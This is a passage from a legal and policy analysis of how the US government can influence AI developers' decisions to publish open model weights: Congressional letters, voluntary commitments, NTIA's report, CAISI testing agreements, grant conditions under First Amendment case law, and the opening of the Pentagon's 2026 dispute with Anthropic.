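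A takedown would still have some effect, because many people would not bother to look for a mirror, and a careful business might not trust a copy from an unknown uploader, who could have altered it. Removal would be more effective against an obscure model that few people had downloaded, such as a version of a popular model that someone had retrained to help with weapons, than against a famous release that thousands of people had copied on the first day.

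Surviving copies could also weaken a lawsuit. A researcher who can get the same weights from another site has lost only some convenience, which a judge may doubt is a real injury. A developer could still argue that it had lost its main audience, since Rosado won her injunction while her replacement group was running.

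## The senators' letter to Meta and the voluntary commitments of 2023 to 2026

In 2023, two senators sent Meta critical questions about a leaked model, and the White House persuaded seven companies to make safety promises. These methods were gentler than those the Justice Department later used on Apple, and neither stopped anyone from publishing weights.

### A letter about a leak

Meta announced its LLaMA language model in February 2023 and gave the weights to approved researchers. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. On June 6, the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

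In their letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023), the senators accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and make it harder for a few companies to dominate AI. But they complained that Meta had released LLaMA with hardly any safeguards. As an example, they said LLaMA wrote a note from someone posing as a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to write. They thought Meta should have foreseen that the model would leak, and that it appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment.

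The senators gave Zuckerberg nine days to answer nine questions, but they did not ask Meta to stop publishing weights. Among other things, they asked how Meta had vetted the researchers, whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers, and whether it had a policy on when a model is too capable to release.

The two senators could hold hearings, seek subpoenas and propose laws, but they could not fine Meta, deny it a license or prosecute it. They mentioned that Congress was considering legislation and that Meta was under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The decree concerned Facebook's handling of personal data, and the FTC had proposed tightening it a month earlier. Two of the senators' nine questions were about Meta's use of its customers' data, so Meta's lawyers probably took particular care over those. But senators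 don't control the FTC, and these two did not say they would ask it to act.

A court would almost certainly have treated the senators' letter to Meta as persuasion, not coercion. In *Kennedy v. Warren*, decided a month earlier, the Ninth Circuit considered a similar letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Amazon, which criticised the company for promoting a book that she said spread Covid misinformation and asked it to review its algorithms and report back within 14 days. The court found no coercion, largely because one senator had no power to punish Amazon and Warren had not threatened to. Blumenthal and Hawley asked for less, since they wanted information and not a change in what Meta distributed.

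Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach to AI", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. On July 18, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2. Meta had limited the first LLaMA to approved researchers and noncommercial use. Almost any business could use Llama 2 for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

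Meta did address some of the senators' complaints. It published a version of Llama 2 trained to refuse dangerous requests, along with a paper describing how more than 350 people had tried to get harmful answers from the model. But Meta had begun training Llama 2 in January, so it had probably planned much of this safety work before the senators wrote.

The episode suggests that public criticism has little effect on a company with a commercial reason to publish. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. But the episode is a poor test of persuasion in general, because the senators told Meta little it didn't already know. An official who showed a developer that its unreleased model could help someone make a virus might be much more persuasive, but nobody had such evidence about LLaMA.

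Experts who spoke to VentureBeat nevertheless saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, because it arrived as Congress was taking up AI regulation. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he supported a new AI agency. The experts had reason to worry, because that September Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license powerful models, though Congress never created it.

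### What the companies promised in 2023

On July 21, 2023, three days after releasing Llama 2, Meta joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing their models' security, sharing information about risks and publishing reports on what their systems can and can't do. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). One of them was Stability AI, whose openly released image generator Blumenthal and Hawley had criticised in their letter to Meta.

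The companies made one promise specifically about weights, which was to invest in security to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", as PYMNTS's *White House* reports. They would also treat such weights as core intellectual property, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). That meant limiting access to staff who needed it and watching for insiders who might steal the weights.

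This promise covers theft and leaks, so a company that deliberately publishes its weights does not break it. The White House came closest to discouraging open release in its announcement, where it said the companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". That wording still allows a developer to publish after considering the risks.

The commitments also applied only to very advanced models, which the companies defined as those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, so it would not have been covered even if Meta had signed before releasing it. A promise not to publish frontier weights would have changed little in 2023 for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already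 keeping theirs private, but it would have forced Meta to abandon its whole strategy. The White House wanted every leading developer on the list, and Meta probably wouldn't have signed such a promise.

It would be hard to argue that the White House coerced the companies into signing. When it announced the commitments, the White House said that President Biden was preparing an executive order on AI and wanted bipartisan legislation, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. A company might have hoped that signing would lead to milder rules. But officials are allowed to say that they want new laws, and several signers were asking for regulation themselves. The commitments were also meant to last only until regulations covered much the same ground.

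### Could anyone enforce the promises?

The commitments do not specify who will audit the companies or hold them to account, as Fortune (2023) reported at the time. If a signer had left its model weights on an unprotected server, the White House could have complained but could not have fined the company for breaking its commitment.

Contract law is unlikely to make these promises enforceable. A contract normally needs an exchange, and the government gave the companies nothing in return except some good publicity. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. It isn't obvious who could make that claim here, since few people will have changed their plans because of, for example, Microsoft's promise to the White House to guard its model weights.

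A better route is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Section 5 does not require a company to publish a privacy policy, for example, but the FTC can bring a case against a company that publishes one and ignores it.

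The FTC has enforced a voluntary government programme in this way before. Under Privacy Shield, which the Commerce Department ran from 2016, American companies could promise to follow certain rules when handling Europeans' personal data. The FTC brought deception cases against companies that falsely claimed to be members.

Suppose an AI company advertises to hospitals that it has kept all its 2023 commitments, while any of its contractors can copy its unreleased weights. The FTC would have a reasonable case, because a hospital might care about the company's security when deciding whether to trust it with patient records. The First Amendment would not bar the case, since it does not protect misleading commercial claims.

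The case is much weaker if a company breaks a promise about open release. If a developer told the White House that it would not publish the weights of any model that can help make biological weapons, and published one two years later, the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Most people don't choose a chatbot because its maker keeps the weights private. If the developer had meant the promise when it was made, and announced its change of policy before the release, it would be hard to say that the developer deceived anyone.

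Enforcement would also come too late, because it could not retrieve weights that a developer had already published. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so it obtains an order and then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. The threat of an FTC case could make a developer hesitate before publishing, but only if the developer had made a specific promise and expected the commission to act if it broke that promise.

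Relying on deception law is dangerous. Almost every AI company has praised its own safety work, so an administration that disliked an open release could probably find a statement to investigate. Missouri's attorney general used this kind of deception theory when he complained about how chatbots ranked Donald Trump. If the FTC investigated only the developers that had refused a request to withhold their weights, the cases would look like punishment for refusing, even if each complaint were accurate.

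Newer promises may be easier to enforce. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A regulator can check much more easily whether a promised audit took place than whether a company has considered security risks. Directors who have told shareholders about the audit would also have to worry about misleading investors. But an audit of a company's controls does not settle whether it should publish a model, and a developer with excellent controls could still do so.

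### The Commerce Department decides to watch

In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public and report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's adviser on telecommunications and internet policy, did this work. It received 332 comments and held two public events. The order focused on what it called dual-use foundation models, broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

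NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". The report said the evidence could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, and it did not conclude that open weights were safe.

Their main reason was that publishing a model's weights should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models and other existing technology already create. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a closed chatbot, keeping the weights private achieves little. NTIA found that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether the marginal risks of open weights exceeded the benefits.

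The officials also thought that restrictions would cause harm. Researchers would find it harder to examine advanced models, including for safety, and a ban would cut off evidence that the government needed to decide whether to impose one. Investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules, and if those countries kept publishing capable weights, much of the risk would remain.

That last argument has a weakness, since some of the evidence might be an attack. NTIA accepted that signs of danger might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model, and that a capability may be impossible to remove once it appears in an open-weight model. It proposed using closed models as an early warning. When a leading closed model gains a worrying ability, open models will probably gain it later, and NTIA called the interval the "policymaking runway". It recommended that the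 government measure this interval, set thresholds for each risk, and act when a model crosses one.

NTIA illustrated this with a table for weapons. One axis is the expertise a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to no special training. The other is how hard the materials are to buy. According to the table, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions. NTIA offered the table as an example of how to decide and did not endorse these particular thresholds. The table is still more specific than anything in the 2023 commitments, and it includes the useful idea that controlling the materials may work better than controlling the weights.

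The plan depended on expertise that the government lacked. NTIA admitted that officials could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. A model's size was also a poor guide to whether it needed watching. Llama 3 8B had eight billion weights, too few to count as a dual-use foundation model under the order, but it beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests.

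NTIA noted that some commenters believed the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, but it took no position on that view. It suggested that existing export law might support some restrictions, or that the government might order hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, but it did not examine in detail whether the law allowed either. Anyone seeking such restrictions would first need a proper constitutional analysis.

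The report mostly helped developers. If a Commerce official had asked a developer in late 2024 to withhold an ordinary model, the developer could have replied that the department had just recommended against restricting open weights. The recommendation wasn't binding, however, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA and encouraged developers to publish open models.

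The time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one has turned out to be short, only a few months for cyber capability by the British estimate. Congress would struggle to pass a law in that time, and an agency would struggle to write a regulation. An official who sees a dangerous ability in a closed model, and expects an American developer to publish something similar within months, will find it much quicker to call the developer. NTIA sensibly wanted the government to wait for evidence before acting, but a government that waits may have time only for informal pressure.

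### The censorship charge

In December 2024, staff of the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. They argued that officials had pressed companies to build political preferences into their models in the name of preventing bias and misinformation.

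The staff relied heavily on the administration's public statements. Biden's order and the guidance that followed urged developers to prevent algorithmic discrimination and reduce harmful bias. The National Science Foundation had also funded research on tools for detecting misinformation, and American officials had cooperated with foreign regulators who wanted stricter rules. The 2023 commitments partly fit this pattern, because the companies had promised to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination.

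This is good evidence that the administration had views about what models should say. "Harmful bias" is vague enough that an official could easily use it to disguise a wish for chatbots to favor one party. But the First Amendment allows officials to have such views and to urge companies to share them. To show censorship, the committee needed evidence that an official had threatened a company, or at least that a company had changed a model because it feared the government. It had found emails like that in its earlier work on social media, but it had no evidence as strong about AI companies.

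The committee looked for that evidence after making the accusation. In March 2025 its chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to ask for their communications with the Biden administration about AI. The request was sensible, but it would have been better to get the documents first.

The charge is least convincing when applied to open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to give different political answers, so an administration that wanted to control what AI tells people would have had good reason to keep weights private. The Commerce Department had advised against restricting open weights five months before the committee's staff published the charge.

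The staff recommended that Congress avoid needless AI regulation that would give officials coercive leverage over developers. That recommendation is worth taking seriously whatever one thinks of their evidence. *Vullo* shows how regulation can create such leverage, since the state's ordinary power to regulate insurance made Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's so persuasive. A licensing agency like the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed would put every developer in a similar position, even if the agency never misused a license. That risk has to be weighed against the benefit of testing dangerous models, which the staff said little about.

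### The testing agreements

The government began to get earlier access to models in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department's NIST that later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, study their risks, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

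On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports that the department had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards weakened or removed. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the testing could happen in classified settings.

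Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found on May 11 that the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's site. Removing the page doesn't cancel an agreement, but it is an odd way to treat a programme that depends on companies' trust.

NIST did not claim any power to delay or veto a release in either announcement. CAISI can test a model, tell the company what it found and suggest changes, but the company decides what to do. The company has to hand over the model early enough for testing, which may delay a release a little, but it has agreed to this delay and can refuse next time. Because the company keeps control, the arrangement would probably survive even the Fifth Circuit's test for significant encouragement.

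For open-weight models, the agreements matter most before release. CAISI did not need an agreement to test DeepSeek's models in 2025, because anyone could download them, but by then it was too late to advise against publishing them. Testing models without their safeguards is also especially relevant to open weights, since users can remove the safeguards themselves. If a model is dangerous only without its safeguards, it may be safe enough to offer through a company's servers, but the company would have a strong reason not to publish the weights.

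Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have all published the weights of some models, so the agreements could let officials raise concerns about an open model before its release. But the companies' most advanced models have mostly stayed closed, and most of the record of cooperation involves those models. We can't tell from that record whether a developer would hold back an open model because CAISI disliked its test results.

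According to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, the White House publicly called on Meta in June 2026 to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others had done. Refusing to sign has become harder because a White House request is more difficult to ignore than a letter from two senators.

CAISI's value as a source of neutral advice also depends on its distance from the White House, which has shrunk. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were reporting informally to a White House office. A developer that the centre's scientists warn about a dangerous model may now wonder whether the warning comes from the test results or from the President's advisers. If it suspects the advisers, it may distrust a true warning or obey a false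 one.

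## Federal money and computing power as conditions on release

An agency that pays to train a model has a stronger claim to decide what happens to the weights than one that only tests it. Federal grants and computing power support a modest share of American open-weight development, mostly at universities and nonprofits. So far the government has used this support to get more models published, but it could instead require recipients to withhold their weights. The Supreme Court has set rough limits on such conditions when they affect speech.

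### What the government supplies

The clearest example of federal support for open models is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to contribute $75 million to the project, and Nvidia added $77 million. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, leads the work with teams from four universities. Ai2 publishes its training data and methods as well as its weights, so other researchers can see how it built a model. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the project's computing cluster came online in May 2026. By then OMAI had supported Molmo 2, a model that can track objects through a video. A version with eight billion weights beat the original 72-billion-weight Molmo on important tests.

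The government is also helping to make open models. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for scientists, starting with Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with the company Arcee. Argonne National Laboratory, one of the department's research centres, promises that the release will include the weights and a technical report.

Genesis-Science-1 is a small part of the Genesis Mission, which Trump began in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 278 projects that the Energy Department had selected, as well as contributions from more than 15 agencies. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to Skinner (2026). Many of the projects apply AI to problems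 such as drug discovery and may never produce a model worth publishing.

Researchers who need computer time can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led partnership. Its pilot began in January 2024 and has served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026). NSF is now paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre with a partner in Texas. Companies supply some of NAIRR's resources, and NSF counts more than 25 private partners. Some of them, including Nvidia, publicly support open weights and might object if an agency used their donated equipment to discourage publication.

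The government's influence over chips, power and land matters more to large companies. Because the Commerce Department issues chip licenses, its officials could make the kind of implied threat that *Vullo* forbids. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the Energy Department identified 16 federal sites for possible data centres and chose four for a first round. Two other projects, in Richmond and Ohio, have entered a federal fast track for permits. Regulators have told all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. These efforts had not produced a completed data centre by late August 2026.

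### A policy of openness, so far

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should "create a supportive environment for open models". According to the plan, startups could build on open models without depending on a closed provider, hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data could run them privately, and academics need weights for rigorous experiments. The plan also gives a strategic reason, that American open models might become the global standard.

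The plan's practical steps were all meant to make open models easier to build or use. Officials proposed expanding NAIRR and helping small businesses adopt open models. They also wanted a financial market in computing power, so startups could buy what they needed without signing long contracts with cloud companies. The Wilson Center found real progress on NAIRR but no sign of a federal market. Universities have therefore gained more from the plan than startups have.

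Officials have not reversed the policy since, though they considered acting against open models in July 2026. In August they exempted open models from the new review framework. The White House also published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) that month, which names 15 critical technology areas. Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the strategy never mentions open weights. This omission is weak evidence that the policy has changed, because the strategy's lists are not meant to be complete and the Energy Department launched its open-model initiative the same month. The White House science office still has to publish a separate AI plan, which should be more informative.

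Industry is lobbying Congress as a precaution. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers in December to preserve that access, citing benefits such as lower AI costs. The Action Plan would not protect developers against a new law, and a new president could abandon it without anyone's approval.

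The simplest way to reverse the policy would be for NSF to let OMAI expire and spend the money on something else. Ai2 would have no right to a replacement grant. NSF could also favour closed projects when choosing among applicants, and a rejected applicant would struggle to prove why it had lost. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court gave the government considerable freedom to apply subjective standards in awarding competitive grants. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether new grant guidance will increase political influence over research funding, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*. Kratsios defended the changes by arguing that traditional peer review can discourage ambitious proposals.

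If an agency ended Ai2's grant, Ai2 could afford to train fewer models but would still be free to publish them. An agency that wanted to keep particular weights private would have to attach a condition to its funding.

### What the government may ask of those it pays

The government imposes an unconstitutional condition when it offers a benefit only to those who give up a constitutional right. Whether the Constitution protects publishing weights is unsettled, so this section assumes for now that a court would treat weights as speech.

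In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold rules that barred staff in federally funded family planning projects from advising patients about abortion or referring them for one. Doctors and clinics had argued that the rules censored them. The Court reasoned that the government may pay for one kind of advice without paying for another. A clinic that took the money could still provide abortion counselling if it used other funds and kept that work physically separate from the federal project.

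*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) involved grants for fighting HIV abroad. Congress had barred recipients from using the money to promote prostitution, a condition nobody in the case challenged, and had required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Groups that worked with sex workers feared that the policy would alienate the people they were trying to help. It would also restrict what they could say at conferences they paid for themselves. The Court held, six to two, that the policy requirement violated the First Amendment.

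Chief Justice John Roberts explained that Congress may specify what a programme pays for but may not use the programme's money to control speech outside it. He admitted that the distinction is "hardly clear", because an agency can always describe its programme broadly enough to include the condition. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the government should be free to choose partners who share its aims. His argument has some force when an agency hires a contractor to deliver its own message, but less when it funds independent scientists.

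### Two clauses for a computing grant

NSF might let a university laboratory use a public supercomputer on the condition that "models trained on this machine may not be published". This condition would look much like the rule in *Rust*, because the government would be limiting the use of its own computer. The laboratory could still publish other models that it trains with its own money, and could argue publicly that the condition is foolish.

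Some agencies would have good reasons, unrelated to suppressing ideas, for a machine clause. One Genesis Mission project will use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on veterans' health records and genetic data. Models can memorise pieces of their training data, so publishing the weights might reveal patients' private information. Another project concerns the design of nuclear weapon components, and secrecy law would already restrict what its scientists could release.

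The laboratory's best precedent against the machine clause would be a case Stanford University won a few months after *Rust*. The National Institutes of Health wanted to control the publication of preliminary results from research on an artificial heart. A federal district judge ruled for Stanford, partly because its researchers, unlike the doctors in *Rust*, could not have discussed those results even on their own time. The Supreme Court had said in *Rust* that the government has less power to control speech through funding at universities, where free expression is especially important.

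The Stanford ruling does not bind other judges, and the machine clause is milder in one respect because the laboratory could still publish a paper describing its model and results. It could also train the same model elsewhere and publish it. A poor laboratory may have nowhere else to train it, but the *Rust* majority rejected a similar argument about poor patients, reasoning that they were no worse off than if the government had funded nothing. The machine clause would therefore probably survive, though it would be safer if the agency confined it to weights and explained why they should stay private.

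How much the condition covered would depend on its wording. Developers rarely train a model in a single run on one machine, and Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of the effort behind a model. If a laboratory ran early experiments on the public computer and trained the final model on a private one, a clause about models "trained on this machine" would probably not cover the result. A clause about models "developed with the help of this machine" would begin to control work the government had not paid for, and might cover everything the laboratory made for years afterwards, because the laboratory would keep using what it had learned.

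If the agreement instead provided that "recipients may not publish any model", the laboratory could not publish even a model it had trained entirely with a private donation. If the university itself were the recipient, computer scientists who had never used the public machine might lose the right to publish their models because a chemist at the university had used it.

The Court rejected a similar restriction in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984). Congress had barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials. The majority objected that a station receiving only 1% of its income from these grants could not editorialise at all, even with private money. That decision and *Alliance for Open Society* together make the blanket clause very hard to defend.

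The agency might reply that computing power is interchangeable, so free time on a public machine saves the laboratory money that it can spend on training a model to publish. Roberts rejected a similar argument in 2013 because the government had no evidence that its grants simply replaced private money. An agency might be able to find such evidence in a laboratory's computing bills, but that evidence would not justify restricting the rest of the university.

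The blanket clause could fare better in court if it allowed recipients to publish through a separate organisation with its own money. In 2013 the Court thought this would not help groups that had to adopt a policy, because they could hardly state one belief and contradict it through an affiliate. The blanket clause stops recipients from publishing but doesn't require them to state a belief, so a separate organisation might solve the problem if it were cheap to set up. Most laboratories would find it a nuisance, and some would stop publishing models instead.

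If courts decide that weights are not speech, the developer loses its First Amendment objection to either clause as applied to the weights. The agency would still need legal authority to impose either clause.

### Permission from Congress

Congress decides how the government spends money. An agency can usually add grant terms that help it carry out a programme, but it can't use a grant to pursue an unrelated policy that Congress never approved. Congress created NSF to promote the progress of science. A general ban on publishing models would be hard to justify on that basis, though a limit on models trained with patient data would be much easier to justify.

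Courts have been willing to enforce the spending laws against this administration. Law360's *1st Circ. Agrees Feds Can't Block Climate, Infrastructure Funds* describes an August 2026 appeals court ruling in favour of conservation groups. The government had frozen money Congress had approved for infrastructure, agriculture and climate projects, and the judges thought the groups would probably succeed in showing that the freeze was unlawful. The groups did not need to show that anyone had punished them for speaking, so a laboratory could make the same kind of claim even if its weights had no First Amendment protection.

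The administration has already tried to use grants to change AI policy, though it targeted state governments. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states whose AI laws his administration disliked. The law firm DWT (2025) concluded that the legality of such conditions would depend partly on the statute behind each programme, and cited the government's disputes with universities as a warning of trouble ahead.

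Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, nevertheless considered the funding provisions the part of the order most likely to affect state laws. They put more than $21 billion from a broadband programme at risk, and a state that needed the money might abandon an AI bill before a court decided whether the threat was lawful. A university might similarly tell a laboratory to keep a model private because of a funding condition that the government could never have enforced.

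An agency that wanted a blanket clause would also have to account for a directive Ronald Reagan signed in 1985, under which the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies them or a statute provides otherwise. A president could replace the directive, but it gives a scientist a good reason to refuse if an official asks her to keep unclassified weights private.

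Congress could settle the question for NAIRR by writing publication rules into law. NAIRR still lacks permanent status, and a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally, according to MeriTalk. A statute that protected recipients' right to publish would stop an agency from quietly changing the terms. Congress could instead authorise restrictions, which would be much more likely to survive in court than a clause improvised by an official.

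### When a funding cut is punishment

Recipients of a conditional grant know in advance what they must do, but the government can also cut off a grant after a recipient displeases it, as it did to Harvard University in 2025. That April the Trump administration demanded changes to Harvard's governance and policies. Harvard refused, and the government then froze its research funding, saying the university had been slow to deal with antisemitism.

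Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September 2025 that the cuts were illegal retaliation. She found little connection between the research and discrimination against Jews, and her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). The weak connection was important evidence of retaliation, because an official worried about antisemitism on campus would not normally begin by cancelling medical research.

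The government appealed, and its lawyer told the First Circuit in October 2026 that "there's no First Amendment right to money", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). He accepted that Harvard could raise legitimate First Amendment objections to government intrusion on academic freedom. But he argued that the grant dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. Some of the grants allowed the government to end them "for any policy reason".

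Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation, not a refund. The three judges seemed sceptical of the government, and one observed that it had made no findings and carried out no investigation. They appear not to have ruled yet.

The choice of court could decide whether a small AI laboratory has any useful remedy. The Court of Federal Claims can award money for a broken contract, but it generally does not hear First Amendment claims. The government relied on a 2025 opinion in which Justice Barrett distinguished challenges to an agency's general policy, which a district court may hear, from challenges to terminated grants. If the First Circuit accepts that argument, a laboratory could still challenge an announced NSF policy against open models in district court, but it might not be able to sue there if NSF only sent it a termination letter.

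A laboratory that lost a grant over its public testimony could sue for retaliation, as Harvard did, even if weights are not speech. If NSF cancelled OMAI because Ai2 had refused to withhold a model, the outcome would be less certain. Ai2 would say NSF had punished it for asserting its right to publish, and NSF would answer that publishing weights is not a right. A university might do better by arguing that its scholars should decide what to publish, since Harvard's case also concerned its academic independence.

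Harvard could also afford to fight. It went without much of its federal research money for months before it won, and more than a year later the government was still appealing. A nonprofit that depends on one large grant might have to lay off its researchers long before a judge heard the case, so the threat of a cut would probably work better against it than against Harvard.

### Who would notice

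Most of the companies that can build very capable open models pay for their own computers. If NSF forbade its grant recipients to publish weights, Meta and Nvidia could still publish theirs. Even in OMAI, Nvidia is contributing slightly more than the government. Arcee secured the computing power for Genesis-Science-1 on its own, according to its *Genesis-Science-1* (2026). The Energy Department could still ask Arcee to delay the release, and it has laboratories and scientists that Arcee would like to keep working with, but it could not base the request on having paid for the computing power.

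Federal computing could become more important. Argonne National Laboratory is to host Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia processors that the Energy Department is developing with Nvidia and Oracle. If outside developers train large open models there, a condition on release in the terms for using the machine would affect models that officials have more reason to worry about. Companies that put data centres on federal land would also need leases, and an agency might add a clause about publishing weights, though it would have trouble explaining how publication relates to the use of the land.

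For now, restrictions on federal money would fall mainly on universities and nonprofits. Their general-purpose models are usually weaker than those from large companies, so withholding them would do little for safety, and it would remove some of the most useful models for research. The nonprofit Ai2 publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its models, which lets outsiders study how a model acquired a bias or a dangerous skill. Most companies that publish weights do not release these materials, and a researcher who lost access to Ai2's work might well turn to a Chinese model.

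The case for attaching release conditions to federal support is strongest in biology. Academic and nonprofit laboratories build specialised models of genes and proteins, and even a small model could be dangerous if it were good at designing viruses. One Genesis Mission project is meant to combine the government's large biological datasets with AI models and automated laboratories. The data may give the government more influence than the money, because a developer can buy computing power elsewhere but may not find equivalent data.

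Federal life-sciences funding already carries a safety condition of this kind. The Wilson Center notes that recipients covered by a 2024 framework must buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that attest to following screening rules. An agency could also require laboratories to test biological models built with federal money or data before publishing the weights, and to withhold any that gave substantial help with making a dangerous virus. The agency would need to set a deadline for the tests and define what counts as failing, so that it could not delay a release indefinitely. Such a condition would probably be lawful under *Rust*, and it would let laboratories publish the great majority of their models. It would not cover a company that trained a similar model on its own computers with non-federal data.

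## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: procurement as leverage

The federal government can also use its position as a customer to pressure a developer. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the administration tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every company that does business with the armed forces. Claude's weights are private and the dispute was not about releasing them, but it is the best evidence of what can happen to an AI company that refuses the Pentagon. Two courts have disagreed about whether Anthropic was punished for what it said.

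### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might choose and fire on a target without a human decision.

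In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to operate weapons on its own, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

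Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

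### The sanctions and their cost

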